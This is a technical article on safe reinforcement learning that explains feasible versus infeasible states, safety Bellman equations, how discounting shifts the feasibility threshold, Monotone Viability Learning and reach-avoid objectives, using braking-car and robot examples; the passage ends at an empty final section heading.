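# Separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states in safe reinforcement learning

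## Safe now and safe from here on

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding it for good results. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the program must not break while it collects the reward. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly and never hit anyone. But sometimes the program can no longer avoid breaking a rule. A robot that moves too fast and too close to a person will hit that person whatever it does next, so the rule "never hit anyone" can't help it choose what to do. Since 2022, a line of research has addressed this problem by setting two goals. The program should earn as much reward as possible without causing a violation if it can still avoid all future violations, and otherwise ignore the reward and keep the harm small.

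### The basic terms

The program is an *agent*. At each time step it is in a *state* $s$, which for a car might be the distance to an obstacle and the current speed, and it takes an *action* $a$, such as braking with a certain force. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a number, the *reward* $r(s,a)$. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network in this literature. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *value function* states the return to expect from a state under a given policy:

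$$V_r^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Without safety rules, the goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes the average of this number over the agent's starting states.

Safety enters through a *constraint function* $h$, a signed number for each state. It is at most zero when the state meets the safety constraint and positive when the state violates it. For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, $h=-d$ will do. Many algorithms work instead with a *cost* $c$, a non-negative penalty for each violating step. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set the cost to 1 whenever $h$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, use $c=\max(h,0)$, so that a worse violation costs more. Either way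 the cost is zero in every state that meets the constraint, so it cannot distinguish a car one meter from the wall from a car a hundred meters away. The signed $h$ can. The expected discounted sum of the cost is the *cost value* $V_c$, built just like $V_r$. (Conventions vary. In the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), $h$ is never negative, and zero means no violation.)

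### The braking car

A state is *safe* if $h(s)\le 0$. That describes the present moment and nothing else.

A car drives at 20 m/s straight at a wall, with no room to steer and brakes that can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, $20^2/(2\cdot 8)=25$ meters. If the wall is 30 meters away, the car can stop with 5 meters left. This state is *feasible*, meaning that at least one policy avoids every future violation. If the wall is 20 meters away, the car has not hit anything yet and $h=-20$ is well within the safe range, but even full braking cannot prevent the crash. This state is *infeasible*, meaning that every policy eventually violates the constraint. States that already violate the constraint are also infeasible.

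In robotics, such a state is called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, a paper on robot motion planning, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. Whether a collision is inevitable depends not only on geometry but also on the robot's state (including its velocity), its dynamics and the limits of its actuators, according to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The dissertation also points out that a map of distances to obstacles does not describe how the situation can evolve.

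Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the test for the braking car as a single function. With $b$ for the maximum deceleration,

$$F(d,v)=\frac{v^2}{2b}-d,$$

and the state is feasible when $F\le 0$. For the two cars above, $F$ is $-5$ and $+5$. This is the safety value $V_h^*$, the worst value of $h$ along the future under the best policy; the braking car is a rare case in which a person can write it down, and in most problems the agent has to learn it. Yang and colleagues assume better brakes, 10 m/s². Put those on the car that was 20 meters from the wall, and its stopping distance shrinks to exactly 20 meters: the state moves to the very edge of the feasible set, though neither the geometry nor $h$ has changed. Speed matters even more than brakes. The lost region grows with the square of the speed, as *The region of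 inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, shows, and for a system with no momentum it shrinks to the obstacle itself. Only then do "safe" and "feasible" mean the same thing.

One experiment gives an idea of how often a state that is safe now is infeasible. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a point mass that must stay between $-1$ and $1$ on a line and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. It draws starting positions and velocities uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, so every start is safe. Of 4,096 evaluation episodes, 350 began in an infeasible state, or about one in twelve, as the stopping-distance formula predicts.

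Feasibility also depends on how $h$ defines a violation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot to stay clear of a region that represents a person. The robot regains its balance after a light push but falls away from the region after a hard one. Their $h$ measures how far the robot's body reaches into the region, so falling away from it is not a violation, and the robot gives up reward to remain safe. If they had counted falls as violations, a push too hard for the robot to stay upright would have put it in an infeasible state.

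A policy can still cause a violation from a feasible state if it acts too late. At 30 meters the driver can coast for 5 meters, or a quarter of a second, before full braking becomes necessary. A policy that waits half a second reaches the 20-meter state, where a crash is unavoidable. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish the feasible set of one policy, the states from which *that* policy never violates the constraint, from the largest feasible set, the states from which *some* policy never does. Yang and colleagues showed the difference with a controller that plans a few steps of 0.1 seconds ahead and checks for collisions only within that window. With a short window, it crashed from states where steady full braking would have avoided the wall, because the collision entered the window too late. With a window of ten steps, its feasible set almost matched the largest one. The feasible set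 of learned policies also grew during training, from small after 10 iterations to close to the maximum after 10,000.

The car at 20 meters will crash whatever it does, but full braking cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to $\sqrt{20^2-2\cdot 8\cdot 20}\approx 8.9$ m/s, so the car hits the wall with a fifth of the energy. For anyone inside, the difference between these two crashes is probably larger than the difference between two safe trips. A method with no objective for infeasible states leaves it to chance whether the car brakes.

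### The budget on expected cost

The standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning does not distinguish feasible from infeasible states. It is the *constrained Markov decision process*: a decision problem with states, actions and rewards as above, plus a cost and an upper limit $\kappa$ on it, the *cost budget*. With $\rho_0$ for the distribution of starting states,

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\big[V_r^\pi(s_0)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\big[V_c^\pi(s_0)\big]\le\kappa .$$

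The objective is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cumulative cost within the budget. This is a natural formulation for many problems, such as those where the cost is fuel or wear and one wants to limit the total. It fits collisions less naturally, because it averages over both time and starting states, which can hide danger at particular moments or from particular starting states.

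The sum measures safety over the whole trajectory, so it can obscure a single dangerous moment. Yu and colleagues object that a vehicle must keep a safe distance at every step, because a good average distance doesn't rule out a crash at one of them. Discounting adds to the problem. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts only 37 percent as much as a collision now.

The average over starting states also hides whether crashes were avoidable. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and ignore discounting. One episode in ten starts 20 meters from the wall, where a crash is unavoidable, and the rest start at 30 meters, where the car can stop in time. No policy can push the expected cost below 0.1, so a budget of 0.05 has no solution. A budget of 0.15 has solutions, but it also permits avoidable crashes in another 5 percent of the episodes, and if late braking earns more reward,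 the optimal policy will use up that allowance. When the car starts at 20 meters, the cost is 1 whether it hits the wall at 20 m/s or at 8.9 m/s, so braking does not reduce it. In the task of Yang and colleagues, the reward is minus the square of the deceleration, so with this cost the optimal action in a lost state is to hit the wall at full speed without braking.

Making the cost grow with the severity of the crash would fix the last defect but not the others. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) adds the practical objection that as a policy improves and violations become rare, the cost is almost always zero, which leaves little to learn from. On a braking task much like the one above, Hao, Liu and Xu also tested four established methods that limit expected cost. From 15 test starts, three of the four broke the physical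 stopping condition at least once. The fourth never did, but its driving cost averaged 39 percent above the optimum, compared with about 1 percent for the paper's own method. Fifteen starts in one simple task are limited evidence, and the fourth method shows that limiting expected cost need not lead to a crash. Still, it is notable that methods designed to respect a budget had trouble with a problem that has a one-line solution.

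Zheng and colleagues consider keeping the formulation and setting the budget to zero, but they find two obstacles. First, the cost is never negative, so $V_c$ would have to be exactly zero, and a learned estimate almost never is. Second, no policy satisfies the constraint in an infeasible state, so the problem has no solution there.

Some papers define "feasible" in terms of the budget. In *FAWAC* (2024), a method for learning from fixed datasets, a state is feasible if some policy keeps $V_c$ at or below $\kappa$. With a budget of 1 and a crash cost of 1, the car at 20 meters would count as feasible. From here on, this report uses "feasible" only in the stricter sense of no future violation.

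### Why one objective is not enough

The alternative is the *feasibility-dependent objective*, which Yu and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2022. From a feasible state, the agent should choose the policy with the highest return among those that never violate the constraint. From an infeasible state, it should choose the policy whose worst future violation is smallest.

A single objective doesn't work well for both feasible and infeasible states. "Maximize return and never violate" works at 30 meters but can't be satisfied at 20. "Minimize the worst violation" correctly produces full braking at 20 meters, but it is useless everywhere else because the car would brake at once, however far away the wall was, and then stay parked. Yu and colleagues make the same point with a robot arm that should catch objects as quickly as possible. The arm needs the safest action only at the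 boundary of the feasible set, where any other action would take it outside the set.

The obvious compromise is to subtract the violation, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that a small weight can permit violations and a large one can make the policy too cautious. In the car example, the penalty should have no influence on the driving far from the wall, outweigh any gain in reward at the boundary of the feasible set, and be the only thing that counts beyond it. No single weight can do all three. The point-mass experiment only partly supports this argument. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 100 kept the harm from infeasible starts as low as FAITH did, but no fixed weight matched FAITH's combination of zero violations and high return from feasible starts.

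Yu and colleagues call it meaningless to optimize the return in infeasible states, and Zheng and colleagues say the same, since a violation will occur anyway. That seems too strong, because a robot that cannot avoid brushing against a shelf could still deliver its parcel. The objective for infeasible states ranks any reduction of harm, however small, above any gain in reward. Few people would object to that ranking for a car about to hit a wall, but when the harm is only a scratch, the designer should decide knowingly whether to adopt it.

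An agent in an infeasible state may be able to return to a feasible one. For example, an agent that has strayed into a hazard zone may be able to drive out, and from then on it pursues its ordinary goal. In a small navigation example by Zheng and colleagues, agents that start in the infeasible region first leave it and then follow a safe path to the destination.

### Reaching and avoiding

That navigation example is what control theorists know as a *reach-avoid problem*: the agent must reach a target set without ever entering a forbidden set on the way. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define success precisely. The agent arrives at the target after finitely many steps, and none of the states up to then lies in the forbidden set. Ganai and colleagues give an equivalent test for a world without randomness. If $\ell(s)\le 0$ exactly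 in the target set, and $h(s)>0$ exactly in the forbidden set, the trajectory succeeds when

$$\min_{t}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{\tau\le t}h(s_\tau)\Big\}\le 0 .$$

The inner maximum is the worst violation up to time $t$, and the minimum is used to find a time at which the agent is at the target and has not yet violated a constraint. For random dynamics, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) studies the states from which the system can reach the target within a time limit, before entering the forbidden set, with a probability above some threshold. Staying inside a safe set until the time limit can be treated the same way, with the safe set as the target and the agent required to be in it at the end.

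Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning keeps "avoid" as a constraint but replaces "reach the target" with "maximize the reward", adding a bonus for arriving or small rewards for getting closer. Pan and colleagues criticize this substitution because a high return no longer indicates how likely the agent is to arrive. The substitution also changes which states count as feasible. The motion-planning textbook gives the example of a car in a dead-end alley that cannot back out. The car can stop there forever without hitting anything, so its state is feasible under the avoid constraint. If its target is outside the alley, the same state is infeasible for the reach-avoid problem.

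Pan and colleagues apply the two-part objective to the full problem. In states where some policy can reach the target safely with at least the required probability, their policy minimizes running costs, such as battery use, while meeting that requirement. In all other states, it tries to raise the probability. Most methods that split their objective by feasibility, including those of Yu, Zheng and Zhang and their colleagues, are of the simpler kind, with reward in place of the target.

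### Learning by doing and learning from records

In *online* reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by acting and observing the results, so its mistakes have real consequences unless it trains in a good simulator. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent never acts during training, so only the finished policy has to be safe. It learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions and outcomes produced by another policy, the *behavior policy*, which is usually unknown and may be a mixture of several drivers or programs. The drawback is that nobody can check what the data leave out. Suppose the records of cars at 20 meters from the wall contain only braking. The value network's estimate for a sharp turn there is then a guess. To judge whether a state is feasible, the agent looks for the action with the lowest predicted violation, so it tends to pick the action whose violation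 is most underestimated. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns that searching over all possible actions therefore makes the hazard look smaller than it is. An online agent would try the turn, crash and correct its estimate, but an offline agent keeps the error until deployment, which is why offline methods hold the policy close to actions that the data contain.

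## Learning which states are feasible

The braking car has a formula for its safety value, but few systems do, so the agent usually has to estimate the value from recorded steps. It can't apply the definition directly, because the definition refers to an endless future, which no agent can observe. Instead, it uses an equation that links each state only to the next one.

### The safety Bellman equation

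Suppose a fixed policy $\pi$ takes the agent from $s_0=s$ through the states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ Its safety value is the highest $h$ on this path, and that worst moment comes either now or later. If it comes later, it is also the worst moment of the path that starts at the next state $s'$. So

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)=\max\big\{h(s),\;V_h^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

If the agent is free to choose, the best it can do is move to the next state with the lowest safety value:

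$$V_h^*(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\;\min_{a}V_h^*(s')\big\}.$$

The second line is the *safety Bellman equation*. Yu and colleagues credit it to *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019), and added the version for a fixed policy themselves. Control theorists already studied the same quantity in continuous time, as the solution of a partial differential equation, under the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. They solve that equation on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Fisac and colleagues instead learned the value from sampled steps, which let them handle a simulated running robot with 18 state variables.

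For the braking car, the formula $F(d,v)=v^2/2b-d$ satisfies the equation. During full braking, the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the car covers, so $F$ stays constant. Weaker braking increases $F$, so the minimum over actions is the current value of $F$. Since $h=-d$ never exceeds $F$, both sides of the equation are equal.

The two equations differ only in the minimum over actions. Solving the equation with the minimum gives the largest feasible set, while solving the fixed-policy equation gives the feasible set of the agent's current policy. For example, if a driver starts full braking only 20 meters from the wall, the safety value at 30 meters and 20 m/s is $+5$ for this driver's policy, but $-5$ with the minimum. Yu and colleagues need the fixed-policy version because the policy they train also pursues reward.

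If the first action is fixed, the same reasoning gives the safety action value $Q_h^*(s,a)=\max\{h(s),V_h^*(s')\}$. With time steps of half a second, coasting at 30 meters has the value $+5$ and full braking has the value $-5$. To remain feasible, an agent can pick any action whose value is at most zero.

All of this assumes that each action in a given state leads to one definite next state. When transitions are random, almost every state has some small probability of leading to a violation, and that probability usually replaces the safety value.

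### A check against a known answer

A learned safety value is hard to check on a humanoid, but there is a standard test problem with an exact solution: the *double integrator*, a point mass on a line whose acceleration the agent controls. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, the acceleration is at most 0.5 in either direction, and the position $x$ must stay between $-5$ and $5$. (The velocity $v$ has the same limits, but no feasible state comes near them.) A mass that moves right needs the distance $v^2/(2\cdot 0.5)=v^2$ to stop, so its state is feasible exactly when

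$$x+v^2\le 5,$$

and the mirror image holds for a mass that moves left. At a velocity of 2, for instance, the mass has to start braking at $x=1$ or earlier. Adding up the areas, only 42 percent of the safe states are feasible. An agent that looked only at $h$ would misjudge more than half of them.

Yu and colleagues trained a policy on this problem and plotted its feasible set over the largest possible one, which they computed with a standard grid solver. The two sets nearly coincide. They also tested two conventional planners. The feasible set of one came close to the largest, apart from differences caused by its coarse grid. The other planner used a *control barrier function*, a hand-designed function that limits how quickly the system may approach the constraint, and its feasible set was clearly smaller. The evidence for the policy's match is limited, because it is a plot rather than an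 error rate and the problem has only two state variables.

Another experiment examined the feasible set of a simulated quadrotor that must keep its altitude $z$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The constraint function combines the two limits by taking the larger violation, $h=\max\{0.5-z,\;z-1.5\}$. There is no exact solution to compare with, but the learned set has the right shape because it excludes states near a limit when the drone is moving toward that limit. A control barrier function with hand-picked parameters excluded every state in which the drone was climbing or sinking, so the resulting policy only flew horizontally.

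### What discounting does to the threshold

The safety Bellman equation has more than one solution, and a network can satisfy it while misclassifying states. Suppose the network gives every state the value 100, and $h$ never exceeds 100. Then $\max\{h(s),100\}=100$ everywhere. The equation holds exactly, so training doesn't correct the network, even though it classifies every state as infeasible.

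Reinforcement learning normally avoids this because its updates are *contractions*: each update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate value functions by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The safety Bellman equation lacks this property, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out. Fisac and colleagues restored it with a discount:

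$$V_h(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big\{h(s),\;\min_a V_h(s')\big\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it stops, and only the present $h$ counts. If two candidate functions differ by at most $D$ at the next state, their updated values at the current state differ by at most $\gamma D$, since taking the maximum with the same $h$ cannot widen the gap. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value. Yu and colleagues train with this update. Zheng and colleagues also use it, but replace the minimum over all actions with an estimate from logged actions.

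For any $\gamma$ below 1, however, zero no longer marks the edge of the feasible set. Let $h$ be $-1$ in every safe state and $M$ in every violating state, and suppose a violation is $k$ steps away and unavoidable. In the violating state the discounted value is $M$. One step earlier it is $-(1-\gamma)+\gamma M=-1+\gamma(M+1)$, and repeating the calculation gives

$$V_h=-1+\gamma^k(M+1).$$

This should be positive for every $k$. But at $\gamma=0.99$ it is positive only up to 324 steps before the violation with $M=25$, and only up to 68 with $M=1$. Any infeasible state further from the violation is wrongly classified as feasible. With $M=1$, raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends the limit from 68 steps to about 690.

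The ratio between the size of a violation and the size of the safety margin thus becomes a hidden setting. Anyone who uses this update has to choose it, even though the undiscounted theory depends only on the sign of $h$. Multiplying $h$ by ten everywhere changes no label, because the ratio stays the same. Making violations count for more extends the warning, but only with the logarithm of $M$.

The same thing happens with a smooth $h$. For the braking car at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value near the boundary is about 2.1 below the true one, which moves the edge of the feasible set from 25 meters to 22.9. A car at 23 meters is then classified as feasible, but it will hit the wall at 5.7 m/s even under full braking. The exact solution of the discounted equation always errs in this direction, because discounting treats the episode as if it might stop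 before some of the later violations occur.

Chen and colleagues tested the discounted update on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The network predicted whether the robot would lose its balance or get hit. Of the states that led to a violation, the network classified 49 percent as safe on flat ground and about 60 percent both on rough terrain and among moving obstacles. Their own update looks further ahead by taking the highest $h$ over a random number of recorded steps, up to 200, and using the network's estimate for the rest. This cut the three error rates to 0.2, 6.5 and 6.1 percent. On the real robot, with people throwing balls at it, their update had an error rate of 31 percent, compared with 72 percent for the discounted update.

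Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to slow learning, because a one-step update passes information about a fall back by only one step at a time. When they cut their own method's look-ahead to a single step, it did about as badly as the discounted update. But this test doesn't separate the effect of slow learning from that of the discount, because their method ignores the network's estimate with a small probability, which makes its average single-step target equal to the discounted target. Whatever the cause, the error rates are very high for an estimate of whether an agent can still avoid a fall.

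### A discount that keeps the sign

The discount can also go inside the maximum. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, developed this earlier approach, which Ganai and colleagues write as

$$V_h(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\;\gamma\min_a V_h(s')\big\}.$$

Unrolling this update gives the highest value of $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ along the path. Because $\gamma^t$ is positive, it never changes the sign of $h(s_t)$, so a state with an unavoidable violation has a positive value however distant the violation is. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) uses this discount to learn from fixed datasets, with the signs reversed so that negative means unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in continuous time, an update of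 this kind is a contraction and its only solution is the sign-preserving value.

The margin between feasible and infeasible states shrinks as the violation gets further away. In the example with $h=-1$ and $M=1$, a state with an unavoidable violation 324 steps away has the value $0.99^{324}\approx 0.04$, and one with a violation 1,000 steps away has the value 0.00004. Every feasible state has a value of exactly 0, because the discounted values along a path that stays safe forever are $-1$, $-0.99$, $-0.98$ and so on toward zero, and their least upper bound is zero. A network therefore has to distinguish 0 from 0.04. Zheng and colleagues raised this difficulty against a cost budget of zero, and the value function that was supposed to avoid it has it too.

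Ganai and colleagues point out that the two discounts coincide if $h$ is replaced with an indicator that is 1 in violating states and 0 elsewhere. The update of Fisac and colleagues can then keep the sign too, but it loses the negative values that made $h$ attractive. With a graded $h$, their update is a tighter contraction, so learning can converge faster, but the threshold is slightly misplaced. The other discount puts the threshold in the right place, but a network can easily miss it.

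### Monotone Viability Learning

One can avoid the choice by using finite horizons. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a method that needs no discount because it works over a bounded horizon, which grows during training. Wang and Zhang also use finite horizons in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They learn from a fixed dataset and replace the graded safety value with a series of yes-or-no questions.

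The recursion starts from $\mathcal K_0$, the set of all states that are safe now. For any set $\mathcal K$, let $\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K)$ contain the states from which some action is certain to lead into $\mathcal K$. Then

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap \mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K_k).$$

The set $\mathcal K_k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for the next $k$ steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car at 20 meters and 20 m/s can stay clear of the wall for 13 steps under full braking, so it belongs to every set up to $\mathcal K_{13}$ and to none after that. The car at 30 meters belongs to $\mathcal K_k$ for every $k$.

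Each set lies inside the one before, so the sequence is monotone and can only shrink. The convergence theorem has three conditions: the set of safe states includes its own boundary, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the distribution over next states changes only gradually with small changes in state or action. Under these conditions, the states that remain after every round are exactly the feasible ones, and they form the largest set of safe states within which the agent can stay forever. The conditions matter for one step of the proof. A state that remains after every round has, for each $k$, some action that keeps the agent in $\mathcal K_k$, but the action may differ with $k$. Because the sets of suitable actions are closed, bounded and nested, at least one action lies in all of them and so works for every $k$.

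**From sets to a dataset.** The true sets are unknown, so Wang and Zhang train one classifier per round. Each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ provides a label:

$$Y_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the step had no violation and } s' \text{ is in the previous estimated set,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The labels are still 0 or 1 in round 50, so they do not weaken with distance, and there is no need to choose a scale for $h$.

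The recursion requires only that *some* good action exists at a state, but the data contain only the actions the behavior policy took. The classifier therefore estimates the fraction of recorded actions at a state that had good outcomes. If the true fraction is above zero, a good action exists. Training gives positive labels far more weight so that failures do not outweigh rare successes, and a calibration step afterward removes the resulting bias. A state stays in the set if its estimated fraction is at least a threshold $p_{\min}$, set to 0.1.

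Wrongly removing a feasible state from the set is worse than wrongly keeping an infeasible one, because only the second error can be corrected in a later round. Other states may then be removed too, if their only safe route leads through the removed state. The method therefore protects *witnesses*, which are states followed by $k$ steps without violations in the recorded trajectory, by keeping them in the set whatever the classifier's output. Without this protection, average cost rose and reward fell on a group of simulated robot tasks.

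**When the data suffice.** A second theorem gives conditions under which the estimated sets are right, for a world without randomness. Let $\mathcal C$ be a set of safe states, and suppose that from each of them the behavior policy stays in $\mathcal C$ without a violation with probability at least $\alpha$. Suppose also that the classifier never underestimates the fraction of good outcomes by more than $\varepsilon_-$ and never overestimates it by more than $\varepsilon_+$. If

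$$\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-,$$

then in every round the estimated set contains all of $\mathcal C$ and no state outside the true $\mathcal K_k$. The left inequality keeps out states with no good action at all, and the right one keeps in states that the data support. With $p_{\min}=0.1$ and errors of at most 0.05 either way, the guarantee covers regions where at least 15 percent of the recorded behavior is good.

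That condition is hard to meet near the edge of the feasible set. When the braking car is just outside its stopping distance, it must brake almost fully to avoid the wall. If the recorded drivers braked that hard in only one case out of fifty, the theorem does not cover these states, and the method will probably discard them unless a witness prevents it. Discarding a feasible state is a cautious error, but an agent needs reliable labels most at the edge. The bounds on the classifier's error must also hold at every state in the current set, which nobody can verify for a neural network from a sample.

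Wang and Zhang measured accuracy on a *Dubins car*, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car moves at speed 1 with a turning radius of 1 and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. The dataset holds 200,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, with steering actions drawn at random or set to full lock. They compared the learned sets with a numerical reference solution on 60,000 states, half of them from a ring around the obstacle. They also ran two other methods: the sign-preserving update of El-Hajj and colleagues, which has access to the exact dynamics, and the discounted update of Zheng and colleagues on the same dataset. Overlap in the table is the number of states in both the learned and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

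| Method | Overlap | Infeasible states accepted | Feasible states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 46 s |
| Sign-preserving discount, known dynamics | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2,985 s |
| Discounted safety value, same dataset | 94.5% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 84 s |

Matching a method that knows the dynamics, in 1/65 of the time, is a good result. The last row is surprising because discounting should make a method accept too many states, but the discounted update accepted no infeasible states and rejected one in 18 feasible states.

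A car that heads straight for the center of the obstacle can still turn away from a distance of about 1.5. From any closer, it crashes within about ten steps. Discounting has little effect here, since a discount of 0.99 takes off only a tenth over ten steps. The method probably rejects feasible states because it takes a minimum over logged actions, and an estimate of a minimum from limited data tends to be too high. Wang and Zhang attribute the rejected states to the zero threshold, which isn't the exact boundary for a discounted value. The threshold is inexact, but by itself that would lead the method to accept infeasible states, not reject feasible ones.

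The short horizon also limits what the test can show. The overlap passed 99 percent after eight rounds and leveled off around the tenth, as one would expect if no unavoidable crash is more than ten steps away. The argument for yes-or-no labels is that they still work when a violation is hundreds of steps away, but the Dubins car doesn't test this. The dataset also suited the task, because it contains plenty of full-lock steering, which is what saves a car at the edge of the feasible set.

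The method also doesn't look infinitely far ahead in practice. Training stops when the fraction of surviving states settles, and the larger experiments allow at most 100 rounds. After 100 rounds, even perfect classifiers would accept a state whose unavoidable violation is 150 steps away. The discounted update with $M=25$ would, in theory, have detected that violation. But the limit of 100 is explicit and can be raised by training longer, whereas the limit of 68 or 324 steps follows from the scale of $h$ and is easy to overlook.

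### Reaching as well as avoiding

In a strict reach-avoid problem the agent has to arrive at a target, so a car that parks safely forever without reaching it has failed. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the states from which the agent can succeed differ from the overlap between those from which it can reach the target and those from which it can avoid every violation. The overlap includes some states from which the agent can't succeed. For example, a robot may be able to reach its target by driving through a hazard, or stay safe by standing still, but not be able to do both. The overlap also leaves out some states from which the agent can succeed. The car that will inevitably hit a wall 20 meters ahead is in an infeasible state, but it can succeed if its target is a line 10 meters ahead, because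 it reaches the line before it crashes.

The two requirements therefore need one joint value. With $\ell(s)\le 0$ in the target set and $h(s)>0$ in the forbidden set, as before, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min\big\{\ell(s),\;\min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

Under the inner part, the agent succeeds if it is at the target now or can succeed from the next state. The outer maximum rules out both if the current state violates the constraint. The agent can succeed from a state exactly when $V(s)\le 0$.

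This equation isn't a contraction either, and Hsu and colleagues add a discount in the style of Fisac and colleagues:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\max\{\ell(s),h(s)\}+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min\big\{\ell(s),\;\min_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The possibility that the episode might stop at any moment helps an agent that only has to avoid violations, because the episode may end before the crash, but it hurts an agent that has to reach a target, because the episode may end before the agent arrives. Hsu and colleagues prove that for every $\gamma$ below 1 the discounted set lies inside the true one, so discounting excludes some states from which the agent could have succeeded but never includes one from which it could not. They also prove that the discounted set grows as $\gamma$ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

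The proof applies to exact solutions, and Hsu and colleagues found that their neural networks still sometimes predicted success when the learned policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6 and 7.9 percent for two Dubins cars with different turning rates, 20 percent for a simulated lunar lander, and 23.3 percent for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it. With an accurate simulator, one can instead run the learned policy from a given state and see whether it succeeds.

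Even so, the joint value was a better training goal than a sum of costs. In one task, a moving point had to reach a target without hitting two thin obstacles. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for collisions, did not learn to steer around the obstacles when the point started below them. The reach-avoid version got nearly every starting position right, and its errors were near the upper edge of the set from which success is possible.

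Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, use a simpler function that records only which event comes first. For a given policy,

$$F^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\gamma^{N_g} & \text{if the agent reaches the target first, after } N_g \text{ steps,}\\ -\gamma^{N_c} & \text{if it violates the constraint first, after } N_c \text{ steps,}\\ 0 & \text{if neither ever happens.}\end{cases}$$

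(This $F^\pi$ is unrelated to the braking formula, and here positive values are good.) A car that parks in a dead-end alley gets 0, so the function distinguishes staying safe from reaching the target. The value is 1 in the target, $-1$ in a violating state and $\gamma F^\pi(s')$ everywhere else. This recursive update is a contraction, so it has a unique solution, and discounting doesn't change the signs. But the margins shrink again. At $\gamma=0.99$, a state 300 steps from the target has a value of only 0.05. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar discounted value that gives a reward only at the first safe arrival in a chosen set, and proves that discounting doesn't change the set of successful states.

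Qin and colleagues use this function to train a policy in rounds. In each round, they estimate the current policy's return and its $F^\pi$, then update the policy. Where $F^\pi>0$, the new policy picks the action with the highest return among those that lead to another state with $F^\pi>0$. Everywhere else, it ignores the return and picks the action that leads to the highest $F^\pi$. In a deterministic environment, the set of states from which the agent arrives safely never shrinks from one round to the next. This set is smaller than the feasible set because it leaves out states from which the agent can stay safe but not arrive, so the agent has less to explore.

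This objective is also split by state, but its second half differs from Yu and colleagues'. Outside the successful set, maximizing $F^\pi$ means reaching the target if possible, otherwise staying safe forever, and otherwise violating the constraint as late as possible, regardless of how severe the violation is. This makes no difference for the braking car, because full braking gives both the latest crash and the mildest one. But if a car could only either brush a hedge now or hit a wall a second later, maximizing $F^\pi$ would lead it to hit the wall.

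## What to optimize in each kind of state

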